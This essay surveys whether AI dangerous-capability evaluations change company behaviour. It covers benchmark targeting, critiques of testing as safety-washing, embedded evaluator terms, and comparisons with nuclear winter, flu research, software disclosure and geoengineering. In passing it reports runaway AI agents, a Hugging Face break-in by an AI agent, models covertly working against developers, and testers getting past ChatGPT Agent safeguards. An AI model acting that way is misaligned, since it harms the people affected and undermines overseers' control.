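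Demand from defenders matters a lot for hacking, because it lets a company compete openly on a skill that attackers also want. Testing hacking costs more than testing ordinary programming, because the test environment has to keep the model contained. OpenAI's private successor to ExploitBench lets the company measure further progress without giving its rivals tasks to train on.

The virology questions are easy to grade and far from saturated, so the prediction that they make a weak target depends on the lack of buyers. For a company with a safety framework, *p* may even be negative. But laboratory skill has legitimate customers, so the prediction is less certain for questions that cover ordinary research as well as weapons.

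*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports no known public benchmark that directly measures how accurate and useful a model's answers to dangerous requests are, and says that publishing one could be a security risk. It instead multiplies how often a model complies with dangerous requests by the model's accuracy on a proxy test of weapons-related knowledge. A model that complies 10% of the time and is 80% accurate scores 0.08. A company with scientific customers might want to raise accuracy and lower compliance. The score could then fall even as the model learned more of what an attacker needs, and anyone who managed to remove the safeguards could use that knowledge.

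### Why AI research is the hardest case

In the comments on bohaska's post, one commenter argued that benchmarks are how people optimize for capabilities, and that measuring capabilities is "a distraction at best" for anyone trying to make very advanced AI safe. Another replied that decision-makers benefit greatly from knowing how close AI is to enabling bioterrorism, cybercrime or automated research. The second commenter wasn't worried about AI researchers "hill climbing" (repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score) on the first two, but thought automated research was "much dicier".

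The critic partly accepted this and limited the original claim to benchmarks for things that companies had some reason to optimize. The critic still worried that dishonest companies might train towards harmful abilities, and that more honest ones might train on biology and chemistry tasks that weren't specific to malicious use. The defender agreed that Humanity's Last Exam was worse in this respect because it was more general, and suggested private benchmarks.

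Their exchange fits the four conditions fairly well, except on cybercrime. No company would advertise a model for committing crimes, but finding and exploiting software flaws is a large part of both cybercrime and the defence against it. OpenAI and Anthropic already supply that skill to selected users, so hacking looks closer to automated research than the defender assumed.

Leading AI companies openly want automated research for themselves, so demand for it is stronger than for any other dangerous capability. Here *p* is so large that even a slow, expensive test could be worth aiming at, and some tests are cheap. Ihle probably spent less than $200 on model access for the whole WeirdML project, and one run on one task typically took 5 to 15 minutes. On the hardest task, which used the most varied images, no model did significantly better than chance, so developers had plenty of room to improve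 their models.

The best counterargument is that leading companies already have better targets. They can test models on real internal research, as Anthropic does with CoBench, which it builds from past faults in its own systems. A public test adds little to that, but it is more useful to a developer further behind, which lacks the internal records and would otherwise have to work out which tasks matter. Even the leaders may train on tasks like those in public tests, though, as METR suspected with Mythos 5.1.

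In Cotra's survey, Jonathan Uesato was more confident about dangerous-capability evaluations than about measuring real-world abilities in general, partly because he thought the evaluations were less closely tied to advancing AI. That reason doesn't apply to evaluations of how well a model can do AI research.

The benefits of testing for automated research are also less certain. Ngo argued that these tests worry only people who already believe that AI threatens human survival, whereas hacking and deception worry almost everyone. A commenter, Daniel_Eth, disagreed because he thought most sceptics dismiss the danger as sounding like science fiction, and that it would sound much less so once AI was automating AI research. If Ngo is right, publishing such a test mainly informs people who were already concerned and developers who want the ability.

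## The case that testing makes release look responsible

Testing could do harm even if no developer treated a test as a target and no elicitation method leaked. Some critics think the main problem with testing is that it gives companies a respectable way to continue as before. An outside group examines a model and publishes a careful summary, and the company releases the model just as it had planned, but the review makes the release look more responsible.

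In 2026 an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, made a sweeping version of this case on LessWrong. The adviser thinks that METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research (which tests whether models covertly work against their developers) do more harm than good, and that they should get no further investment and perhaps should stop. The adviser has a stake in the argument, because the post ends by recommending ControlAI as a better use of readers' time and money.

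### Testing without a law behind it

In its published account of how it expects its work to reduce risk, Apollo Research assumes that regulations will require independent audits, and action when an audit finds something worrying. The adviser answers that no such regulation exists. If a company may release a dangerous model anyway, finding out that it is dangerous achieves little. Testing also uses people and money that could have gone into getting the missing law passed. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

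Commenters replied that relevant laws do exist, listing the EU's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Texas, and South Korea's framework act. One pointed out that the EU's code of practice calls for external evaluations. These replies address Apollo's first assumption much better than its second. A law can require a test without requiring the company to act on a bad result, and the adviser's argument depends only on that possibility.

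A better reply is that testing makes the missing law easier to pass. Legislators can more easily require something that already works, so a profession of experienced evaluators would let them make a voluntary practice compulsory. One commenter called this a chicken-and-egg problem. A rule is hard to pass when nobody has worked out how to apply it, and creating a broad agency to work that out later takes more political will.

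The adviser's claim about diverted effort is also hard to check. It is true only if the same funders and researchers would otherwise have campaigned for regulation, and nobody in the discussion offered evidence either way. One sympathetic commenter thought many people choose evaluation work because it seems cooperative, while advocacy causes conflict. If so, many of them would probably have done other technical work rather than campaigning.

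### Who has to prove what

The adviser next cites the 2023 warning by leading AI experts that AI could cause human extinction. Those experts disagree about how likely this is, when it might happen and how to prevent it, so the adviser thinks a company should have to prove beyond doubt that its research won't kill everyone. Evaluators instead let the company proceed until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, and they leave charities and government institutes to show it.

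It matters a great deal who has the burden of proof, because tests often don't settle whether a model is dangerous. No test can show that a model lacks an ability, as Barnett and Thiergart argued, and the UK institute itself declines to call any system "safe". Suppose testers find nothing alarming in a model but can't rule out danger. The company can release it if the rule allows release unless someone proves danger, but if the rule forbids release until someone proves safety, the company has to hold back that model and nearly every other advanced one. The adviser's rule would therefore work much like a ban, which is what ControlAI wants. People who don't already favour a ban will need some other reason to accept the rule.

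One commenter objected that evaluators didn't put the burden of proof on the public. In common-law countries an activity is legal until legislators restrict it, so anyone who wants AI regulated has to persuade them first. The commenter compared AI with medicines in the United States, where the rules tightened over decades until, from 1962, manufacturers had to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it. That change depended on earlier laws and, by the commenter's own account, on public anger over a particular disaster. The comparison therefore supports preparing early, but gives less reason to expect that test results will persuade legislators.

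The sympathetic commenter also warned that even an accurate finding that a model can't yet cause some particular catastrophe may leave people less worried about AI in general than they ought to be. METR's staff have tried to avoid giving a related kind of false comfort. They publicly corrected the impression that METR had official oversight of all the leading companies and would raise the alarm if something were badly wrong, and said they didn't want to safety-wash by accident.

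### Alarms that nobody acts on

Anton Leicht makes a separate argument in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. He thinks evaluations are essential to AI policy but worries that they are losing credibility. When he wrote, OpenAI's o1 was a current model and no jurisdiction required new models to achieve specific test results before release. Evaluators rarely recommended for or against a release, and companies published worrying results but released the models anyway. Leicht argues that each such release gets officials and the public more used to doing nothing about these results. He concludes that while results have no consequences, growth in the evaluation field may even make matters worse.

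He puts the problem as a dilemma:

- If the results show serious danger now, it is a scandal that companies are releasing these models without oversight. Evaluators should be telling the public so and calling for an immediate halt.
- If the results only show where the technology is heading, the releases are acceptable. But then the alarm is overblown, and it gives sceptics a reason to dismiss the next warning.

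Leicht thought the second description fitted the models of the time. Either way, he thought evaluators would lose credibility if dramatic findings were followed by ordinary releases.

The dilemma leaves out some common cases. A result can justify extra safeguards without justifying a halt, as when OpenAI treated Astra as High for biology while still unsure whether it belonged there. A warning can also be right about a small risk. Suppose ten models each have an independent 5% chance of causing serious harm. The chance that none of them does is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so ten releases without serious harm would not show that the warnings were wrong.

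But Leicht is worried about the politics, and few people in a policy debate will do that calculation. He imagines sceptics pointing out that evaluators had concerns about o1 and nothing bad happened. Evaluators could answer with the 5% figure only if they had stated it beforehand.

Many results can also be read in two ways, which Leicht compares to the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. When testers report that a model did something alarming under certain conditions, people who were already worried focus on what the model did, while others focus on the conditions, often that someone had prompted the model to do it. The two groups will struggle to agree on a threshold for restricting release.

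As a remedy, he proposes that each evaluation lead to a recommendation, ranging from not releasing the model at all to releasing it without limits. He also wants evaluators to say whether a finding concerns the model they tested or progress towards later ones. If evaluators don't want to make recommendations, a neutral body could do so by combining their results. Outsiders could later check whether anyone had raised a false alarm.

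METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) follows part of this advice. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can tell that METR was not predicting an immediate disaster but was still worried about the trend.

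Some evidence suggests that people haven't yet learned to ignore such findings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the reaction to a companion METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report raised concern in the field and led to calls for new regulation, but they came after several months of incidents with runaway AI agents, which had probably made people more willing to listen.

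### Deciding beforehand what a result is for

Richard Ngo made a related complaint in a 2024 thread on safety evaluations. He thought much of the work followed the reasoning that something must be done, this is something, and therefore this must be done. His four criteria for a proposed test were a wide range of measurement, a focus on clearly worrying abilities, scientific rigour and a useful response to the result, and he often saw proposals that met none of them.

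Ngo used "rigour" partly to mean that onlookers should be able to see that the designers couldn't have shaped the test to get the result they wanted. This favours simple tests, because every arbitrary choice is another chance to tilt the outcome. A set of laboratory questions with an answer key does fairly well by this standard, while estimates of how much AI has accelerated a company's research do badly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible readings and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Yet research acceleration is among the things outsiders most need to know about, so insisting on rigour could exclude an important question because it is messy.

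Ngo's criterion that safety tests should mark clear points at which people will act bears directly on the charge that testing excuses release. He thought that test designers who don't know what a high score should lead to would often do more good by working that out than by building the test, especially as nobody else may be doing it. Capability thresholds in safety frameworks are an attempt to meet this demand. For example, OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for Astra.

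Ngo also expected model releases, demonstrations and warning shots to prompt more action than tests. The events of 2026 fit that fairly well. According to NPR, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised deep access for outside evaluators after details of the Hugging Face break-in alarmed the field. But evaluations can be worth doing for other reasons. Ngo accepted that a test might aim at insight instead of persuasion, and a researcher trying to understand a new ability may not know in advance what anyone should do about it.

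### Who decides what evaluators may publish

The adviser also argues that evaluators depend on the companies they examine. Companies decide whether and when evaluators get access, and what they must keep confidential. The adviser reports hearing from insiders that they would lose access if they criticised a company in public, and quotes METR's chief executive as denying that METR's work up to then had provided "meaningful oversight". People also move between the companies and the evaluators. METR's chief executive used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and several leaders of the UK institute came from the same companies.

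Leicht adds that the same funders often support both evaluators and the policy groups that want to make evaluation compulsory, so opponents can describe the groups' campaign as advocacy for the evaluators' own jobs. He suggests that evaluators become ordinary for-profit contractors, less driven by a mission, and that governments or civil society groups decide what they should test.

One commenter replied that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee, because expertise is scarce, and that critics should judge evaluators by what they do rather than whom they know. The adviser answered that when people conceal things, their associations are still evidence, though weaker. Another commenter thought at least one competent evaluator with no ties to the companies' social circle would help.

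Public criticism doesn't always end an evaluator's relationship with a company. In May 2026, METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. Other evaluators may still have kept quiet to protect their access, and nobody outside could tell.

The new access came on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's criteria for an evaluator, which include owning no equity in the company it evaluates and not depending on that company for money or operations. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives more of the terms. METR's staff have roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them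 as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR voluntarily.

OpenAI followed a month later. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, it named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside them). The terms differ by assessor. The table draws on Anthropic's statements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and further Apollo terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

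| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company laptops and office space | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
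| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified | How redactions affect its conclusions, and when OpenAI declines to confirm something | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

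Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with authority over the company will see what the public can't. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

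OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's September principles include time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. There is a good case for a delay when a finding describes a security flaw that attackers could use, but a much weaker one when it describes how the company behaves.

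Anthropic has already redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment of research acceleration. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described in October. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so concern about helping rivals became a reason to withhold evidence from the public. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list much of what was missing, but readers have to take a good deal on trust. Earlier in the year, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR said it had noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

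OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

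Access to employees was already contentious. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. According to their letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns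 or speaking out" and gave few further details.

Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. The researchers' letter said they feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If other employees have become more guarded as a result, outside evaluators will learn less from them, even if OpenAI had good grounds for what it did.

### Has an outside test ever held back a model?

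The adviser's one checkable claim was that, to their knowledge, no external evaluation had ever forced a company to do anything, and no company had blocked, postponed or constrained a model before release because of one.

To count against this claim, a result would have to come from people outside the company and lead the company to accept a limit it would otherwise have avoided. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's delays to Astra don't qualify, because both companies relied mainly on their own assessments. They do count against the broader idea that dangerous-capability tests never restrain anyone. A government order counts only if an outside test lay behind it, so the US government's move in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which Lawfare described that October, isn't a counterexample by itself.

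Government testers have changed products. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attack using them got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute was testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week. This work is useful, but any company would want to fix a hole in its own security, and a one-day repair requires little sacrifice. In a later account of its external testing, OpenAI wrote that such assessments had shaped its deployment decisions, but that could mean much less than postponing a release.

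The closest thing to a counterexample is a change in how OpenAI monitors training. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The testers, one from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. That same month, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as Astra. If the test prompted the change, an outside evaluation constrained how a company develops its models. But the Hugging Face incident had already given OpenAI strong reasons to extend its monitoring, so it might have done so anyway.

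So the claim holds for blocked and postponed releases, at least in these cases, but is doubtful for milder constraints. Timing may be part of the explanation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its release. By then a company has paid for the training and planned the launch, so acting on a worrying result is most expensive at that point. Apollo adds that testing the final version couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

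Embedded evaluators can look earlier, when a company still has less drastic options than cancelling a launch, but the company may not take them. The evaluators themselves warn in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Apollo's work at OpenAI will run for four months, and Transluce's was due to start only in early December.

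## What earlier research on dangerous technologies led to

Researchers in other fields have also studied grave dangers in the hope that people in power would act on their findings, and some of that work is old enough for its effects to be visible. Four cases differ in whether researchers measured a danger that already existed or had to create it to study it. The weapons behind the nuclear winter studies of 1983 already existed, as did the software flaws that security researchers found. But virologists who wanted to know whether bird flu could spread between mammals made viruses that did. Research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight falls in between, because most of it consists of calculations about something nobody has done on a large scale.

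### Nuclear winter

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues estimated how smoke from a nuclear war would affect the climate. They argued that soot from the fires would rise into the stratosphere, spread around the world and block sunlight for months. In their main scenario, a war using 5,000 megatons of explosive power, land temperatures fell to about −20°C after a month and stayed below average for 300 days. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reviews the debate that followed.

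Nobody could directly measure how a nuclear war would affect the climate, so researchers had to model it. The first model was one-dimensional, and critics said it ignored important feedbacks. Many later studies found less drastic cooling, though most still found serious global effects. Researchers still disagree. Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a war between India and Pakistan using the same scenario and climate model as an earlier group, and found no nuclear winter where that group had found large effects. The two groups differed mainly in how high they expected the smoke to rise.

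Congress held hearings on nuclear winter in 1984 and 1985, ordered the Defense Department to assess the research, and required the government to seek joint studies with the Soviet Union. The Defense Department replied that the findings "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war, which was already its policy, and that the United States shouldn't relax its deterrent because of them. In 1986, GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (GAO is the congressional audit office) called nuclear winter a plausible theory with numerous uncertainties.

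Most others who cited the finding also did so to support what they already wanted. Sagan, an opponent of the arms race, called for cutting the world's arsenals below a threshold he put at 500 to 2,000 warheads. President Reagan cited nuclear winter in support of his missile defence programme, and Soviet officials cited it against American plans for limited nuclear war. Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, found the same split among strategists. Hawks used the data to argue for modernised and "environmentally sensitive" weapons, and doves for arms control.

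In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, and much larger cuts came after the Cold War. Historians disagree about how much the theory of nuclear winter contributed to these reductions. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, thinks others have been too quick to dismiss its influence. Knoblauch (2014), reviewing the article, contrasts it with the work of Lawrence Badash, who concluded that the theory did little to shape policy. Rubinson found more effect in the Soviet Union, where dissidents used the theory to challenge their government and some leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev, listened.

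The best direct evidence that nuclear winter research influenced Gorbachev is a remark he made in 1994. Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* quotes him recalling how he felt on taking control of the Soviet arsenal: "And I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" But he had just said that a thousandth of the arsenal was enough to destroy all life on earth, so he had reason to be alarmed without the climate research. Zubok also describes other strong motives. Gorbachev wanted money and attention for domestic reform, he thought the economy couldn't sustain another round of the arms race, and the Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 1986 shook the whole leadership. The Politburo had also agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war.

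There is also little evidence from the time. The CIA admitted in *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, from December 1984, that it didn't know what Soviet leaders privately thought. Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" that nuclear winter significantly affected the arms reductions. Gorbachev wanted disarmament for other reasons, and nuclear winter probably strengthened that wish, but nobody has shown that it changed the date or size of any cut.

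Nuclear winter was in some ways an easy case for restraint. The harm would have reached the attacker's own country, so no government could gain an advantage by causing more of it. Both superpowers still mostly fitted the finding into their existing arguments, which is discouraging for anyone who expects measurement alone to produce restraint.

### Bird flu in ferrets

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. Kawaoka's version was a hybrid with a human flu virus. Virologists use ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people, and some scientists doubted that it would ever spread easily. The experiments suggested that a few genetic changes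 might be enough. However, the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air survived, so the virus may have become less deadly as it became easier to spread.

Neither team could have learned this from wild viruses, which didn't spread this way. Work that gives a microbe new or stronger abilities is called gain-of-function research. Its supporters say it helps them prepare vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve.

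The first limits came within months. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked the two teams and their journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which they extended to a year. Here there is strong evidence that the public controversy caused the pause, because the researchers gave it as their reason. But the board reversed its advice on publication in March after seeing revised papers, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

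The next pause began in October 2014, when the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Announcing it, the White House cited biosafety incidents at government laboratories that summer, where staff had mishandled anthrax and H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The ferret experiments had made officials worry about this kind of research, but the accidents seem to have determined when they acted. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a system for reviewing individual projects.

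Much stricter limits followed Covid-19, which some people suspect began with an engineered virus. President Trump ordered a new suspension in 2025. It halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) went further and prohibited federal funding for seven kinds of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. These include making a microbe more transmissible or changing which species it can infect, where the consequences for society could be serious. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Because the prohibition came about 15 years after the ferret experiments, and after a pandemic, it is weak evidence of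 what the experiments caused.

Some critics think the rules now stop useful work. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research into detecting and treating disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, told Huxiu's author that the policy could be either too loose or too strict in practice.

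All these limits applied to the research. That makes sense when the experiments themselves create the danger, but stopping them doesn't make wild bird flu any less dangerous. If the results prompted health agencies to watch wild viruses more closely, that was a separate benefit.

### Software flaws

Software offers much better evidence, because researchers have found thousands of flaws and can compare what happened to each one. Someone who discovers a flaw can tell only the company that makes the software (the vendor) or tell everyone. Publishing the flaw pressures the vendor to release a fix (a patch), but it also lets attackers learn about the flaw.

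Vendors do respond to the pressure. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure raised the instantaneous probability of a patch nearly two and a half times. This is the chance that a vendor that hasn't yet patched a flaw will do so in the next moment. To see what it means in days, suppose the chance is the same every day. If *h* is that daily rate, half of all flaws have a patch after

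ln 2 / *h* days

Multiplying *h* by 2.5 divides this time by 2.5. If vendors would patch half the flaws within 100 days without disclosure, they would patch half within about 40 days with it. Vendors also patched more severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies.

Disclosing security flaws speeds up attackers too. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed only to a limited audience. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, although the total volume of attacks didn't change. The effect was larger when there were many new flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched security staff. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, based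 on security alerts from 960 clients of one company, also found faster attacks but a slightly lower total volume.

A patch can reveal a flaw, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks on it, while patching a secret one caused a spike in attacks that gradually declined. On average, patched flaws attracted more attacks than unpatched ones, whether secret or public. Attackers can still exploit patched flaws because many users take a long time to install patches.

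Users are exposed from the first attack until the patch, so disclosure helps them only if it brings the patch forward by more days than it brings the attack forward. Suppose that without disclosure the attack would come on day 70 and the patch on day 100, leaving users exposed for 30 days. If disclosure moves the attack to day 5 and the patch to day 40, the exposure rises to 35 days, even though the patch comes 60 days sooner.

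The effect of disclosure also depends on what is published. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on an analysis of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When someone published working attack code before a patch existed, criminals got a head start and companies were no quicker to fix the problem. This is consistent with the finding that disclosure speeds up patches, because a description of a flaw can put pressure on a vendor without giving attackers a working tool.

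Security researchers have largely settled on the compromise of reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing it after a deadline. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero began using 90 days in 2014. The deadline gives vendors a reason to hurry, and the private report gives attackers less time to exploit the flaw before it is patched.

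Of the four cases, software disclosure has the clearest evidence that published findings change behaviour. But nobody chose at random which flaws to disclose, so the published flaws may have differed from the others in ways that also affected patches and attacks.

### Reflecting sunlight

A later proposal for cooling the planet drew on some of the science behind nuclear winter. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen co-wrote the 1982 paper on smoke that Sagan's study built on. In 2006 he published an essay calling for research on putting sulphur into the stratosphere, where it would form tiny particles that reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had already shown that sulphur could have this effect, cooling the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. The effects of a deliberate programme on rainfall, the ozone layer or international politics are much less certain.

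Many scientists worried that the research itself would make people feel less need to cut emissions. Climate researchers call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where people with cover may take more risks. Experimenters have tested for this moral hazard directly. It resembles the fear that AI evaluations make people complacent.

- Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to spend money on offsetting emissions. Those who had learned about the sulphur method contributed more than those who hadn't, apparently because they saw it as a threat.
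- Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested 2,284 Americans. They looked at donations and clicks on petitions as well as at stated support for a carbon tax, and found no meaningful effect in either direction.
- Raimi and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, did find a drop in support for cutting emissions when a text presented such methods as a major solution. It also dropped when the text presented them as disastrous. A text that described them as a small part of the answer had no such effect.

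Just learning about the technology doesn't seem to weaken people's support for cutting emissions, but a strongly slanted description can. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is better evidence of cause than anything in the nuclear or flu cases. But it mostly covers how ordinary people respond right after reading a short text. An oil company or a finance ministry might respond quite differently, and over years rather than minutes.

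People in power may also act on the fear of moral hazard when it does not occur. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had groups of players try to prevent a simulated climate disaster. Citizens kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, so they avoided geoengineering even though the group would have done better with it.

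Opponents have limited geoengineering research. In 2010 the countries in the UN biodiversity convention made a non-binding agreement that nobody should carry out climate-related geoengineering without an adequate scientific basis, except for small controlled studies. In 2021 a Harvard team called off a balloon flight in Sweden in response to objections from the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. The flight would have tested equipment without releasing any particles, so the objection was mainly to where the research might lead. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

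Mexico's decision to prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, announced in January 2023, came instead after an American start-up, Make Sunsets, had released balloons containing sulphur dioxide there without permission. The company sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions. It has put the idea to commercial use, but it launched only small balloons, and nobody has shown that less scientific research would have kept it out of the business.

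### What carries over to AI

These four cases can't show how often measuring a danger leads to restraint. All of them are famous controversies, and a finding that everyone ignored, or that led a laboratory to stop quietly, would be much less likely to become famous. People might also disagree about what counts as restraint, for example when work resumes after a one-year pause. Even if the four cases were a random sample and two showed restraint, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The cases are more useful for seeing how a finding can lead to a limit and what can prevent that.

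Testing a finished AI model is mostly like measuring an existing danger. A model that can find flaws in a browser can do so whether or not anyone tests it, though elicitation may add some ability. The main worry with an ordinary test is what other people will do with the information. Training a model to be dangerous in order to test it is closer to the ferret experiments, so comparing all dangerous-capability evaluation with gain-of-function research misses an important difference.

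But AI testing can also go wrong in the way laboratory work does, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. Unlike a researcher doing calculations about soot, an evaluator who gives a capable agent hacking tools needs containment, even if the agent's abilities came entirely from earlier training.

The software record is encouraging for AI findings that a developer can repair. OpenAI fixed the flaws that outside testers found in ChatGPT Agent as promptly as a good software vendor would. But a company can't release a small patch that removes a general ability, such as skill at finding software flaws, and leaves the model's programming skill intact. It can add filters or restrict access, but these leave the ability in place and don't affect a rival's model. In the earlier formula, publishing such a finding may bring *a* forward while *m*, the date of the repair, never arrives.

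Defenders can sometimes fix the weaknesses that a dangerous capability would exploit. If a new model is good at finding flaws in browsers, browser makers can use it to find and patch those flaws before attackers get similar models. This is a good reason to give defenders early access and to delay the publication of technical details. This approach works less well against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than sending out a software update. For automated AI research, it is hard to say what the equivalent of a patch would be.

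The flu case shows the importance of a simple means of control. American officials could stop many gain-of-function experiments by withholding money, because the government funded them. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all such work, including privately funded work, would need further legislation. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. Leading AI companies pay for their own training runs, so a government could not stop one by cutting off a grant. It would need a law, the companies' agreement, or control over something they depend on, such as chips.

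Accidents and unauthorised acts played a large part in several of these limits. The 2014 funding pause followed laboratory accidents, Chernobyl pushed Gorbachev towards disarmament, and Mexico acted after the balloon launches. Earlier research may still have helped people understand what had happened and given them proposals to take up. If AI follows the same pattern, evaluations could matter a good deal without directly causing any limit, but their influence would be very hard to separate from that of an accident.

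## Whether test results change what companies release

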